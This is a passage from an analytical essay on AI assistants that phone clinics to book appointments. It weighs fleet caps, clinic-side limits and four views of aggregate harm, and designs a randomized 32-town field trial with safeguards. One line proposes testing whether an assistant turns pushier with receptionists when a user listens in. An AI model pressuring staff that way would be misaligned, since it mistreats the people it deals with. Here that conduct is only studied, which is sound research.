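The operator has that count for its own fleet. It can assign each copy two clinics at random, cap hourly enquiries to each desk, and pass an objection raised in one call to every later copy. It can also release a new version town by town and follow up 200 random contacts at each stage. As before, these measures mean that its users will often miss the earliest appointment.

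Only the clinics can limit the total demand from all developers' assistants. They can send a busy signal, make unconfirmed bookings expire after a set time, and tell operators which slots went unused. They could also publish their free appointments in a form that software can read, so that assistants wouldn't need to phone. Like the redesigned street that Graubohm and colleagues suggest, this would remove the hazard instead of relying on everyone to be careful. But assistants would then compete for appointments instead of the phone line, so clinics would need to limit how many slots anyone could hold.

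### Where the four views disagree

People could agree on most of this design and still disagree about what to do first. Those who think consideration depends on seeing reactions would have the assistant phone instead of filling in forms, because a voice can reveal irritation, and ask whether this is a good time. Those who worry about total effects would object that the question takes time. When the desk is nearly full, this courtesy to the receptionist can make the people behind the caller much worse off. If it adds 15 seconds to each of the four assistants' calls there, where a call normally takes three minutes, the average time rises from 60 minutes to about 92. At a desk with only one such call an hour, it rises by less than half a minute.

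People who favour better reporting would release the assistant early in a few towns, because they expect reports from clinics to reveal mistakes that nobody foresaw. People who favour planning ahead would wait until it could avoid foreseeable mistakes, since a report comes too late for the first patient affected. They would also let a copy of the assistant contact more clinics when it judged their desks to be quiet, whereas a fleet-wide cap would apply regardless of that judgement.

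A field trial could test these priorities against each other. It would need several developers and the clinics in, say, 32 towns to cooperate. Researchers would try four changes to the assistants and randomly assign each of the 16 possible combinations to two towns, so each change would be on in 16 towns and off in the other 16. They would take measurements for four weeks with no changes, then run the trial for twelve weeks.

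| Change | View it tests | Result that would support the view |
|---|---|---|
| Copies listen for objections, ask about them and stop if told to | Consideration depends on seeing reactions | Staff lose less time, even to faults that researchers plant without telling the designers |
| Operators choose clinics at random and cap enquiries per desk | Harm exists mainly in the total | Waiting times fall, and the other three changes barely affect them |
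| Clinics report unused slots and waits, and developers must respond within a week | Only a way to report effects is missing | Harm declines gradually as developers correct their assistants |
| Copies list who may be affected and hold one slot at a time | Agents can plan for people they can't see | Harm falls from the first day, including in towns without reports |

Several changes may work, and some may work only together. For instance, if planning helped only in towns where clinics also sent reports, the copies' guesses about other people would evidently need correcting. Timing also matters, because a fall on the first day can't come from reports that nobody has sent yet.

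Researchers should measure waiting times, abandoned calls, unused slots and staff time, along with how soon users get an appointment. Complaints would be far too rare to rely on. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* reports 1,816 complaints in about 1.68 million visits to primary care doctors in 2021, or 108 per 100,000. At that rate, a clinic with 500 visits a week would receive six or seven complaints on any subject during the whole trial. Waiting times are more likely to reveal an effect. If towns' average waits have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, a comparison of 16 towns with 16 others has about an 80% chance of detecting a 6-minute difference. Detecting smaller effects would require more towns, or careful use of the four weeks of earlier measurements.

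The user should listen in on a randomly chosen half of the calls, to test whether this makes the assistant pushier with receptionists. Researchers would also have to count calls from assistants outside the trial, since capping some fleets could let the others make more calls. Callers on hold can't each give consent, so an ethics board would have to approve the plan, and urgent lines should be excluded. If the average wait in any town rose ten minutes above its earlier level, the assistants there should stop phoning until the researchers had found out why.
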